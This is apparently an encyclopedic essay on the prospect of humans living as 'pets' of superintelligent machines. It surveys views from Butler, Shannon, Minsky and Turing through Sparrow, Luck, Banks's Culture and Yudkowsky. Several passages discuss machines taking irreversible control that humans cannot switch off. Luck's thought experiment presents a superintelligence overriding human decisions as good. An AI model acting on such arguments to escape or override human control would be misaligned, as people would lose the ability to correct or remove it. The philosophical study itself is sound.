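# How people respond to the prospect of humans becoming subordinate to machines

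## Where the idea of humans as pets of machines comes from

The pet scenario is a hypothetical future in which humans survive because more powerful machines choose to keep them. It is part of a wider debate about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Much of that debate concerns whether such a system would kill everyone. In the pet scenario, people may even be healthier and richer than before, but machines make the final decisions about what happens to them. For more than 160 years, writers have compared people in this condition to horses, dogs and household pets, and they disagreed from the start about whether anyone should accept it.

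Some people find the prospect so degrading that they say they would rather die. Others think a well-kept life is plainly better than none. These are stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case. People might choose differently if the case arose, and neither their answer nor their choice would show how well they would live afterwards.

Subordination means that machines hold lasting, final power over what happens to humans. Status loss means only that humans no longer rank first in intelligence and power, whether or not anything treats them badly. Many of the best-known remarks on the subject move from one to the other without distinguishing them.

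### The comparison with domestic animals

The idea of humans as pets of machines goes back at least to June 1863, when Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote to the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". His letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler traced all machines to a common ancestor, the lever. He argued that usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals, and he described the pocket watch as a smaller, finer descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day be to machines what intellect had been to humans. He concluded that humans were building their own successors and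 would, over the ages, become the inferior race.

Butler then predicted that man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Man would continue to exist, would even improve, and would probably be better off tame than in his present wild state. Butler expected machines to be kind because people treat their own animals well on the whole, and because machines would need people to feed them, mend them and above all build new ones. His argument depends mostly on the second reason, which he recognized would hold only until machines could reproduce without help, and he noted that machines were already making other machines. The first reason is harder to take at face value. He supported it with the claim that meat-eating has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away, which reads like a joke at the expense of anyone comfortable with the arrangement.

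At the end of the letter Butler reversed himself, calling for "war to the death" against every machine and a return to humanity's primeval condition. If readers thought this impossible, he added, that proved their servitude had already begun. The letter is satire, so it is hard to be sure which position he meant, if he meant either.

Butler returned to the theme in 1872 in *Erewhon*, a novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. He repeated his comparison with the horse and the dog in almost the same words, but this time the fictional writer of a treatise against machinery reports it as other people's opinion. This writer complains that many people "seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future" because they expect to be better off in it. He objects to the dishonour rather than to any pain, and he acknowledges that giving up machines would cause much suffering in the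 present.

A century later two American scientists gave the image its modern form, and in both cases the wording needs care. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, has become famous for a sentence that pictures humans as the dogs of robots. The version in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* ends "and I'm rooting for the machines". Shannon did say something close to each half, but in answer to different questions.

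*Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987) is an interview in which Liversidge asked Shannon whether he found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. Shannon did not, and said, "I am rooting for machines." His wife Betty added that some people get very angry when he says that. Several questions later, Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said that he could, that he saw no limit to what machines might do, and that he could visualize a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". He did not say whether he would welcome that change. Quoting the two remarks together would suggest that he did, but the first came in a conversation about chess and the second in answer to the question about friendship.

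In *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, Fehlinger (2001) passed on an obituary notice, written within days of Shannon's death, that already ran the two sentences together and credited *Omni*. The magazine's editors may have joined them, since the interview *Omni* published in August 1987 differs slightly from the version Liversidge later reprinted. Shannon's other recorded views do not fit the spliced reading well. He told Liversidge that he did not know whether machines would replace people, and according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* he doubted that they "would take over".

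The word "pets" owes much of its popularity to *Life* magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and interviewed Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Darrach described a computer in charge of a nation's economy or nuclear defences that comes to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligation, and that could then destroy the social order or destroy man. Darrach then quoted Minsky as saying that once computers got control, humans might never get it back, and would live only for as long as the computers allowed. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *Life* also printed that last sentence in large type as a display line, without this context. In the passage, being kept as pets is a lucky outcome for people who might otherwise be dead,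 and nobody recommends it.

It is uncertain whether Minsky said the line about pets. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gathered complaints about Darrach's 1970 article in *Life*. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him. Years later he said that one of them, a forecast of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, was "made up". Darrach also wrote that the robot had the makings of a lunar explorer, although according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor. None of the specific complaints that Muehlhauser reproduces concerns the line about pets, so they don't settle whether it is genuine. The line is good evidence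 of what *Life* told its readers, but much weaker evidence of what Minsky believed.

### Wounded pride and lost power

Immediately after the remark about pets, Darrach reported another worry among the researchers around Minsky. They told him that even if no catastrophe followed, a machine more intelligent than man would deal "a severe shock to man's sense of his own worth". The machine's greater intelligence would be enough to cause this shock, even if it never took control.

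The British mathematician Alan Turing had written about that feeling twenty years before. In his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) called one of the objections he expected "Heads in the Sand", which held that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the matter. They like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably *necessarily* superior, because then man is in no danger of losing "his commanding position". Turing expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it.

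Turing did not think the objection substantial enough to need refuting. He jokingly suggested that consolation would be more appropriate, and that perhaps people should look for it in the transmigration of souls. His underlying logic is sound, because a conclusion can be humiliating and still true. But he was guessing at other people's motives and cited no study of what anyone felt. He also conflated being superior with holding a commanding position. These are different, and a person might mind losing one much more than the other.

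In 1951 Alan Turing distinguished between machines controlling humans and machines merely surpassing them. In a lecture on intelligent machinery, he argued that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and would soon outstrip human powers. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had described in *Erewhon*. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he considered a milder case in which people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

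Sigmund Freud supplied the usual language for this kind of humbling in a 1917 essay. He claimed that science had dealt human self-love three blows. Copernicus took the earth out of the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and Freud's own psychoanalysis showed that the conscious self is not master in its own house. In 1967 the historian Bruce Mazlish proposed the loss of a sharp line between humans and machines as a fourth step, and commentators on AI have made similar additions since.

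Freud's account of the blows science dealt to human pride is a weaker parallel to subordination to machines than it looks. Those blows changed what people believed about themselves but took nothing else from them, such as rights or property. A machine that outthinks humans could hurt their pride without taking decisions out of their hands, though it could do both. Freud also did not show that the earlier blows had hurt people very much. The historian Dennis Danielson has argued that writers before Copernicus commonly regarded the centre of the universe as its lowest place. If so, leaving it was hardly a demotion. Freud also had a motive for telling the story as he did, because it placed his own theory alongside those of Copernicus and Darwin.

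### Four outcomes

Butler, Turing and Darrach were describing different futures, and "machines surpass humans" fits all of them. It helps to separate four.

| Outcome | Do humans survive? | Who holds the final power? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | Not humans |
| Cruel rule | Yes, in misery | Machines |
| Kind rule (the pet scenario) | Yes, perhaps comfortably | Machines |
| Loss of first rank only | Yes | Humans |

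Subordination to machines can mean cruel rule or kind rule. Humans lose status in every outcome considered here in which they survive, which explains much of the confusion, because people use objections to one outcome against another. Suffering is an objection to cruel rule but not to kind rule. Hurt pride is an objection to kind rule, but it applies equally to a world in which humans stay in charge of machines cleverer than themselves. An objection specific to kind rule has to concern power, as does the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that a kind master is still a master. People also disagree about how likely each outcome is. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, came to expect machines that look after people, while others doubt that a superintelligence would spare humans at all.

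The line between kind rule and mere loss of rank is less sharp than a table can show, because humans may formally keep control but lose it in practice. Darrach described how this could happen without malice: doctors rely on computer diagnosis, economic planners hand over decisions that have grown too complex for them, and the Department of Defense gives up human direction of strategy for speed. He then asked why people would not simply unplug the machine. He attributed to Minsky the answer that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off its food supply, and would also leave the United States at the mercy of the Russians. Butler's 1863 test was similar, holding that if people can no longer bring themselves to destroy their machines, they have already begun to serve them.

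So a future belongs in the bottom row only if people could switch the machines off without consequences they couldn't bear. By that standard, some arrangements in which humans give all the formal orders would be closer to kind rule than to human control.

Much of the modern discussion uses the term "existential risk", which covers more than human extinction, though many people take it to mean only that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the term its standard definition in 2002, defined it as a risk where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world could meet the second condition even if billions of people lived long and pleasant lives in it, as long as they and their descendants had permanently lost most of what they might have become.

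Whether kind rule meets the definition depends partly on whether the rule is permanent, since a century of subordination from which humans recover would not qualify, but more on what counts as human potential. Someone who takes it to mean health, knowledge and enjoyment could argue that good keepers would fulfil it better than humans ever did, but no keeper could fulfil it if it includes self-government.

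Under Bostrom's wording, a magnificent machine civilisation that kept a few humans might also count as potential fulfilled, because machines built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), refers instead to the destruction of *humanity's* long-term potential, and he explicitly includes worlds in which people survive under a dystopia they cannot escape. Under either definition, a percentage given for "existential catastrophe" from AI is not the probability that everyone dies, unless the person giving it says so.

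### Three comparisons

Whether a person would accept life as a machine's pet has no answer until somebody names the alternative. Three alternatives come up in the literature, often without a label:

1. a world in which nobody builds a superintelligence;
2. certain death;
3. a gamble, such as an uprising, that ends either in death or in something better than being a pet.

Butler's treatise-writer in *Erewhon* compared being kept by machines with giving them up. His readers could still give them up, though it would take sacrifice, and he thought they should. In the line attributed to Minsky, machines already have control, and the alternative to being kept is death. A reader can agree with both, holding that it is dishonourable to build one's own masters but lucky to be kept by them once they exist.

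A woman might score three futures by how good they would be for her: 0 for death, 40 for life as a well-treated pet, and 100 for her life as it is now. Without changing her values, she would reject the pet scenario if the alternative were a world without superintelligence and accept it if the alternative were certain death.

Now suppose she is offered a gamble that gives her present life back with probability *p* and otherwise kills her. If she judges gambles by their average value, this one is worth 100 × *p* to her, and she should take it whenever *p* is above 0.4, so at even odds she fights. She takes that risk for a decent chance of her old life and would still choose subjection over certain death, though an onlooker might well report, wrongly, that she preferred death to subjection.

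In general, the lowest acceptable chance of success equals (pet − death) ÷ (free − death), where each word stands for the score a person gives to that future. Health economists use the same method, called the standard gamble, to measure how bad people think an illness is. The worse a person thinks the pet scenario is, the lower the chance of success they will accept to escape it. They will choose certain death over it only if they score it below death, which is a far stronger position than disliking the scenario or being willing to risk their life to avoid it.

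People do not follow this formula exactly when they weigh gambles, and many would want better odds than it requires before risking their lives. They may also be thinking about their children or the species. A mother who would rather die than live as a pet might still refuse to make that choice for her daughter.

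## The case against living under kind machines

The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have made well-known arguments against the pet scenario, while granting that the machines would be kind and people would live in comfort. Sparrow argues that people would be unfree however well the machines treated them. Yudkowsky argues that people lose something when greater minds do everything that matters. Both mainly compare the pet scenario with a future without such machines above people, and neither argues that death would be better.

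### Freedom under a kind master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from the line about pets that *Life* attributed to Minsky, which he takes to be genuine. He observes that most people who worry about superintelligence want to make it friendly, and he thinks they are working on the wrong problem. To explain why, he uses a theory of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit is the leading modern defender of republicanism, a tradition going back to the Roman Republic in which being unfree means having a master.

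In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit said that for the Romans, a free person was one without a "boss". Their standard illustration was a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. Such a slave might never receive an order he minded, but he would do as he liked only because his master let him. A more familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous in 1958 as negative liberty, counts people as free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. The slave is free by that standard, and Pettit thinks this shows that the standard is wrong.

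Pettit's word for what the slave suffers is domination. In his 1997 book *Republicanism* he gave three conditions for it. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so "on an arbitrary basis";
3. the interference would affect choices that are otherwise open to the other.

The first condition requires only the capacity to interfere, so a master who never interferes still meets it. The third condition ties domination to particular choices. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes a choice as a set of options that exclude one another, cover all possibilities and are up to the person choosing. An employer might therefore dominate a worker in her choice of when to take a holiday but have no power over her choice of religion.

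Interference is "arbitrary" when the powerful party can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to respect the interests of the people affected as they themselves judge them. It need not be random or cruel. Taxes and speed limits interfere with everybody, but Pettit does not count them as domination in a well-run democracy, because citizens can challenge them and remove the people who impose them.

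Suppose a student lives rent-free with an uncle who adores her but could evict her tomorrow. Her friend rents a room from a bad-tempered landlord who inspects it every month but can evict her only by proving in court that she has not paid. The friend puts up with more interference, but on Pettit's account she is freer in her housing than the student because she does not depend on her landlord's goodwill.

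Sparrow thinks that people living under a friendly superintelligence would be in the niece's position in everything they did. A pet may have the run of the house, but only as long as its owner allows it. He calls this slavery, which is normal republican usage but a strong word for the pet scenario, since slaves generally have to work and pets rarely do.

### Would a better machine help?

Sparrow considers several ways of improving the machine, such as having it interfere with people only for their own good. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that people can be free under a power only if they are able to resist it.

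A superintelligence might also ask people what they want and then carry out their wishes, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed. Humans would act as the legislature and the machine as the executive. Sparrow concedes that this idea has some merit. But he argues that a government is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". It has to give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens have to be able to check its power when they are not convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. The writers Sparrow is answering generally assume that a superintelligence could outwit every attempt to limit it. Nobody could overthrow such a machine, so it would keep following people's wishes only because it chose to.

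*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies Pettit's standard to a superintelligence with a limited role in government and also concludes that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate people who lacked effective control over it. Rost adds a difficulty that Sparrow does not discuss. To contest a decision, people must be able to tell that it goes against their interests, and Rost argues that this takes minds roughly comparable to the ruler's. A machine might promise to reverse any decision people objected to and still rule unchecked, because nobody could work out which decisions to object to. In Rost's view, better institutions would not solve this problem, and political philosophers need new theory for it. This leaves open whether Pettit's standard, which he developed for humans governing humans, suits this case.

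The hardest case for Sparrow is one in which engineers somehow ensure that the machine never wants to harm anyone and never wants to change that about itself. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against human interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that something with such limits would count as an agent. If the machine's motives could never change, any mistake its designers had made about human interests would also be permanent.

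This is the weakest part of his argument, because the distinction between a machine that will never want to harm people and one that cannot want to is very fine, and it's hard to see why so much should depend on it. Philosophers disagree about the underlying issue. As Goldwater explains in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think unfreedom depends on how likely interference is, while Pettit holds that slavery and unfreedom are linked by definition. If Carter and Kramer are right, people living beside a machine that will almost certainly leave them alone are almost as free as they would be without it, and a guarantee is worth a great deal. On Pettit's view, a guarantee does nothing for their freedom.

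Even on the view based on probability, the guarantee would have to be extremely reliable, because people could never take the power back. A machine with one chance in a thousand of turning hostile each year would have a better than even chance of doing so within 700 years.

### Looking a machine in the eye

Pettit also offers a check he calls the eyeball test. In a free republic, citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even when one is rich and the other poor. If they can't, they feel dominated, and they probably are, assuming people usually judge their own relationships accurately.

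Sparrow writes that a superintelligence is unlikely to have eyeballs, and that gazing into its security cameras would reassure nobody. He expects people to pander to it, as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them. People might live in fear that their luck would run out, and worrying about how the machine would react would make it hard to plan. He thinks anyone whose life another person can upset on a whim will recognise the situation, and mentions women and employees in particular.

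Sparrow cites no studies to support these predictions about how people would feel and behave. The comparison with women and employees may also be misleading. An employee who watches her manager's moods has often seen what happens when he is in a bad one, but people might not be so watchful around a machine that had treated everyone well for two centuries. Young children in ordinary families do not grovel to their parents, although they depend on them for everything.

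Sparrow partly anticipates this. Even if people were not afraid, he writes, they would know that they survived only because the machines allowed it, and that is enough to make them unfree. But if so, the eyeball test adds little. Pettit does not allow people to become free by learning to like their situation. In *Freedom*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher discusses Pettit's view and gives the example of a prisoner who adapts his preferences to the warden's. People who looked contentedly into the machine's cameras would pass the test but, by the same reasoning, still be dominated. Sparrow's argument therefore rests on the claim about power, and would stand even if his predictions about fear and flattery were false.

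Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all, though he says he struggles to form an opinion on how likely superintelligence is. Despite using words like "slaves" and "disastrous", he concedes that there may be circumstances in which humans should agree to become pets, provided they recognise the prospect as "threat rather than promise". If an asteroid were about to kill everyone and only a superintelligence could stop it, a person could accept everything he says about freedom and still hand over control.

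### The parallel with God

The most detailed reply is *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) by Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia. Luck first explains why the question matters. Most people board planes despite the risk of a crash, because planes usually land safely. If the best possible outcome were a traumatic hijacking that everyone survived, people could decide to stay home without knowing the odds of a crash. Likewise, if being kept as pets is the best people can hope for from superintelligence, and that is bad, they have no reason to build it, assuming the alternatives are not worse.

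Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want to be dominated, they should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want one to exist.

The third step depends on the claim that a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices, which for Pettit means interfering in ways those people do not control.

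Luck then puts God in the machine's place. To avoid depending on any one religion, he uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of a being that is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers that such a being would also be good, because it would know the best thing to do and nothing irrational could stop it. Luck's argument requires only a God who matches the friendly machine in power, knowledge and goodness, even one who has never interfered in the world. Luck argues that if Sparrow's reasoning works, people should want there to be no God. He expects this to trouble anyone who would like God to exist, believer or not.

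Luck considers four differences that might clear God of the charge of domination but not the machine. The first is that God is good, but Sparrow has already said that benevolence does not prevent domination. The second is that God might consult people before acting, but they could no more remove God from power than they could remove the machine. The third concerns agency, since Sparrow questioned whether something that could never form certain desires would be an agent. Luck answers this well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. A perfectly good God could not form immoral desires either, and few people would deny that God is an agent. The fourth is equality, but nobody could look God in the eye as an equal either.

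Many people would first point out that Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas a machine is good only if its makers succeeded. Luck does not treat this difference separately. It is an excellent reason to trust God more than the machine, but Sparrow can't easily use it, because on Pettit's account power that people do not control dominates them, however reliably its holder behaves well.

Sparrow could give a better answer. His paper is about whether to build something, and nobody is deciding whether to create God. A person might accept a ruler who existed before the universe and still object to a company manufacturing one. Some people would also accept Luck's conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and did not want the universe to be like that. Someone who feels as Nagel does would not see the parallel as an objection to Sparrow.

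Luck finds slight support in Pettit's book, where Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he describes. Luck allows that this may be rhetorical. Pettit appears to worry that ordinary humans are too corruptible to run such a republic, which is different from recommending that a machine rule them.

### Luck's argument about optimal freedom

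Luck finds no difference that helps, so he suggests giving up the first step, that people should want to be free. He imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humanity to transform itself, but people become decadent despite the machine's efforts. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against human interests and stops the attack.

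The future in which the machine stops the attack is clearly better, even though the machine dominates humanity in it. Luck concludes that people should want a superintelligence that never acts against their interests *for the wrong reasons*, rather than one that never acts against them at all. They should want what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while leaving something able to interfere when interference is right.

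Luck supports this with the example of parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it altogether would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more than freedom from domination. Luck adds that the benefits of interfering must outweigh the harms, so it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. He uses the example to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children.

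The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that freedom outweighs everything else. Luck also considers what humans might do to others if nothing could restrain them, which Sparrow leaves out. But Luck concludes that if a friendly superintelligence turned out to be bad, this would not be because people had less freedom, so long as the right kind of agent had reduced it, and the argument does not establish that. His two futures show that a loss of freedom can be worth accepting, but not that it stops being a loss. Luck himself treats it as a loss in his example of the scolding parent, where he says that the good done by interfering must be weighed against the loss of freedom. Sparrow can agree with all of this, because he allows that people might sometimes have to accept being pets.

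Luck's argument also depends heavily on which futures he compares. He considers a machine that cannot restrain humanity and one that has uncontrolled power over it, and leaves out everything in between, such as a machine that can only stop attacks on others, or human institutions strong enough to do the same. He mentions terrorists as people whom someone ought to dominate, but stopping a crime does not require a ruler whom nobody can remove. Police forces that answer to courts and voters regularly arrest terrorists, and Pettit's account already allows for power of that kind.

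The larger difficulty is knowing whether the machine has the right reasons. Luck assumes that it does, but people deciding whether to build one would have to find out, and if Rost is right, they might be unable to tell even after it had taken charge. Parents are a reassuring example partly because other adults can watch them and intervene, and because childhood ends. Luck ends by saying that he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, and he hopes only that he would not begrudge its existence if it were.

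Sparrow does not appear to have answered Luck in print. In February 2024, a month after Luck's paper was accepted, the University of São Paulo's Institute of Advanced Studies publicised a talk by Sparrow, *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*. The summary of the talk repeats his original argument almost word for word.

### The Culture

Much of the popular debate about rule by kind machines concerns the Culture, a fictional society that the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks introduced in *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. In it, many billions of humans live alongside artificial superintelligences called Minds, which run its great ships and artificial worlds. The Culture has no money, because it can make practically anything anyone wants. Its people are healthy and beautiful, have glands that release pleasant drugs on demand, and live for about four hundred years before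 most choose to die.

In Banks's Culture, machines have taken over even criminal justice. The Culture assigns a "slap drone" to a person who has committed a serious crime, whether they like it or not, and the drone follows them around to stop them from committing another. The philosopher Joseph Heath uses this example in *Why the Culture Wins* (Sci Phi Journal, 2017), where he admires Banks for thinking through what technology would do to social institutions.

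Banks also presented objections to life in the Culture. *Consider Phlebas* follows an agent who fights the Culture because he thinks it will end everything that gives life meaning. Banks wrote that the Culture could satisfy every desire of its people from within except "the urge not to feel useless". It addresses that urge by sending some of them to improve less advanced civilisations, often by stealth.

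The novels are useful in this argument because they describe a form of rule by kind machines in enough detail for people to say exactly what they dislike about it. But they are not evidence of how people would fare under a superintelligence.

### An extra lion

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now best known for arguing that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but in a 2008 blog post, *Amputation of Destiny*, he criticized a future in which machines treat people well. He called the Culture the utopia to beat, but objected that its people have plenty of complicated games and few challenges with lasting consequences. He also argued that because they ask a Mind for what they want, they have little reason to become stronger or cleverer themselves.

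Yudkowsky's main complaint is about the Minds, and he explains it through C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children join the fight against a witch who rules the country as a tyrant, but Aslan, a talking lion, is the one who defeats her. He had already mustered the armies before the children arrived, and nothing in the plot explains why he needed them. The children are "just along for the ride", and Yudkowsky thinks the story would work better without the lion.

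The Minds do the same thing to the people of the Culture. Yudkowsky separates this from the complaint that the Minds meddle in human affairs and use people as pawns. He asks readers to imagine the same society, with the same technology, lifespan, wealth and freedom, but without any Minds "to usurp the role of main character". He thinks most people would prefer it. A reader who answers that nobody could have the technology without the Minds is already admitting that people lose something by accepting the Minds to get it.

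As Yudkowsky sums up the problem, the Minds could manage well without the humans, but the humans "need to be needed". Sending people out to do good works would not solve this, because a Mind could do the same work better and faster, and the work would end once there was nobody left to rescue. He wants people to make their own future.

Yudkowsky does not object to greater minds as such. He assumes that the universe already contains beings far more impressive than he is, and says this doesn't bother him. He would like humans to grow into Minds themselves, gradually, at whatever pace makes for a good life. Until then, he would either keep superintelligences off the "playing field" where people live or create new people whose emotions let them live happily beside greater minds. His objection is therefore not to losing status, since humans could rank far below some distant intelligence and still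 have everything he wants for them.

Yudkowsky's objection also differs from Sparrow's, and a future designed to meet one could easily be open to the other. A superintelligence that watched over the earth, prevented disasters and otherwise left people to their own projects might satisfy Yudkowsky, but Sparrow would say that it dominated everyone. A machine that did every job better than people could, but that they could switch off whenever they liked, would pass Sparrow's test and still leave them with the feeling of uselessness that worries Yudkowsky.

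### What readers objected

Several people who commented on *Amputation of Destiny* did not share the preference. One wrote, "I do not care, as long as story continues." He would not be the main character in any case, he pointed out, so he saw no reason to care whether the leading parts went to humans or Minds. This is a powerful objection. Even if humanity is the main character today, almost every individual has a negligible influence on the course of history, and most people do not seem to find their lives worthless for that reason.

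A narrower form of Yudkowsky's argument still holds. The bus driver has no say in the future of the species, but her passengers need her to get to work, and her children need her at home. The Minds could take over the driving and much of the teaching and comforting too. That would be a loss even to people who don't care about being the main character, though it's far from obvious that a child would stop needing her mother because a machine gave better advice.

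Other readers denied that being surpassed makes an activity pointless. One recalled a scene in Banks's novel *Look to Windward* in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, probably with ease, but it tells him that this takes nothing away from his achievement. The reader remembered a comparison with climbing a mountain that one could reach by helicopter. Another reader pointed out that people still play chess decades after computers overtook the best players. These examples show that people can enjoy doing something that machines do better, but they apply less well to work that people value because someone else needs the result. If a surgeon's patients did better under a machine, she would be unlikely to keep operating for the satisfaction of it, and her patients would be unlikely to agree to it.

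A similar argument suggests that not all self-reliance is valuable. One reader observed that people call a plumber when a tap breaks and do not regret their lost independence. Perhaps they want responsibility for their main goals and are glad to be rid of the rest. Yudkowsky would probably agree, but someone would still have to decide which tasks matter, and people will disagree about that.

One critic complained that Yudkowsky was only stating his intuitions, which most of humanity might not share, and asked what the point was of hearing his "wish lists". Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how else to argue about what people value for its own sake. He could only describe a future vividly and see whether readers wanted it. That seems a fair defence of his method, but it means that his conclusion holds only for people who share his reaction. Another reader remarked that most people already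 believe in an all-powerful being who looks after them. Some of them might find life under the Minds familiar.

The hardest objection for Yudkowsky is that his own solution may recreate the problem. If people can grow into Minds, some will grow faster than others, and the slower ones will live beside minds far greater than their own. If that makes people feel superfluous, it may not help much that the greater minds were once people like them. Yudkowsky suggested fencing off the people who grew too fast, or making time pass more slowly for them so that everyone advanced together. A reader replied that people care how fast their minds run, and that different speeds would split society into groups that could no longer talk to one another.

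One reader wrote that people who need to feel needed should live wherever they like, "but please send me to the Culture", and that anyone whose life lost its meaning because the option existed should modify themselves and leave others alone. This would suit everybody if both kinds of society could exist side by side. But if the Minds hold final power over both, the people who chose to live without them do so with the Minds' permission, which is the same complaint Sparrow makes.

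### Is freedom only a kind of insurance?

The argument resumed in 2026 among readers of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi. Mowshowitz had called the Culture a disastrous scenario, though he added that many others were far worse. This surprised one reader, who had always thought of freedom as extremely useful but not valuable in itself. If something really did know better than he did what he wanted, he saw no reason not to defer to it. He compared the Minds to an airline pilot, since passengers pay to put their lives entirely in the pilot's hands.

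Another reader answered that the people of the Culture are pets, because they cannot hold a Mind to account. In one of his examples from Banks's novel *Excession*, a group of Minds plots to start a war so that they can remake a cruel alien species, and no human can stop them. In another, a Mind reads people's thoughts without their consent, a serious wrong in the Culture, and the other Minds punish it with an insulting nickname. A pilot, by contrast, gives up control when the plane lands, and a court can send her to prison for what she did in the air. Humans' loss of power to the Minds would be permanent, "but benevolence may only be temporary".

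The first reader replied that this simply rejected the assumption that the Minds are benevolent, and he had a point. If freedom matters because a kind ruler may turn cruel, people who were certain of the ruler's kindness would have no use for it. The objection would then be to the risk of cruel rule. That would still be a very good objection, since nobody has explained how people could become certain that a ruler will stay kind. Sparrow's objection is different, because he holds that people lose something even if the kindness lasts forever.

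The same reader complained that people struggle to accept a story about truly benevolent beings and will invent "a dirty underside" for it. This can make opinion about the pet scenario harder to measure. A person who says she would hate to live under kind machines may not believe the machines would be kind, and her answer may be poor evidence of how she would feel if she did.

### What evidence could test

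Sparrow's central claim is about what freedom is, so no experiment could refute it. Even if every human under a kind superintelligence were delighted, they would all still be unfree by Pettit's definition. But people will reject such a future for Sparrow's reason only if they care about this kind of freedom, and researchers can test whether they do. They could describe two futures with the same comforts and treatment, only one of which lets humans switch the machines off. If people value the switch only as insurance, their preference for it should shrink as they become more confident that the machines will stay kind. If it does not shrink, many of them probably share Sparrow's view.

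Testing his predictions about fear and flattery requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers would need to compare people who are treated equally well but differ in whether anyone could take that treatment away, such as workers with equally decent managers but unequal protection against dismissal. If insecurity alone makes people anxious and deferential, the less protected workers should be more anxious and deferential even if nothing bad has ever happened to them.

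Yudkowsky's argument depends much more heavily on psychology. He assumes that people have a strong need to be needed, that games and affection would not satisfy it, and that living among far more capable minds would frustrate it even in someone who had grown up with them. Studies of people who have retired, lost their jobs or seen a machine overtake them at their own skill bear on the first two assumptions. The last is harder to test because everyone available to study grew up in a world where other people needed them for something.

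## The case for accepting a lower place

People who say they would accept life under more powerful machines hold different views. Some think a comfortable, dependent life would be good. Some claim only that it would be better than death, and Sparrow could agree with them and still call it slavery. Others don't much mind whether humans keep their rank, or even survive, as long as the machine minds that replace them are worthy successors.

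### The family pet

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak is probably the best-known person to have welcomed the pet scenario. At a technology conference in Austin in June 2015, he said that robots would one day be in charge and would treat people much as people treat dogs. Snyder (2015) reported in *Apple’s co-founder* that Wozniak now found this comforting and expected it to turn out "really good for humans". Wozniak reasoned that the machines would be clever enough to know that they had to preserve nature, including humans, and that they would help people because people had been the "gods originally". He thought all this was hundreds of years away.

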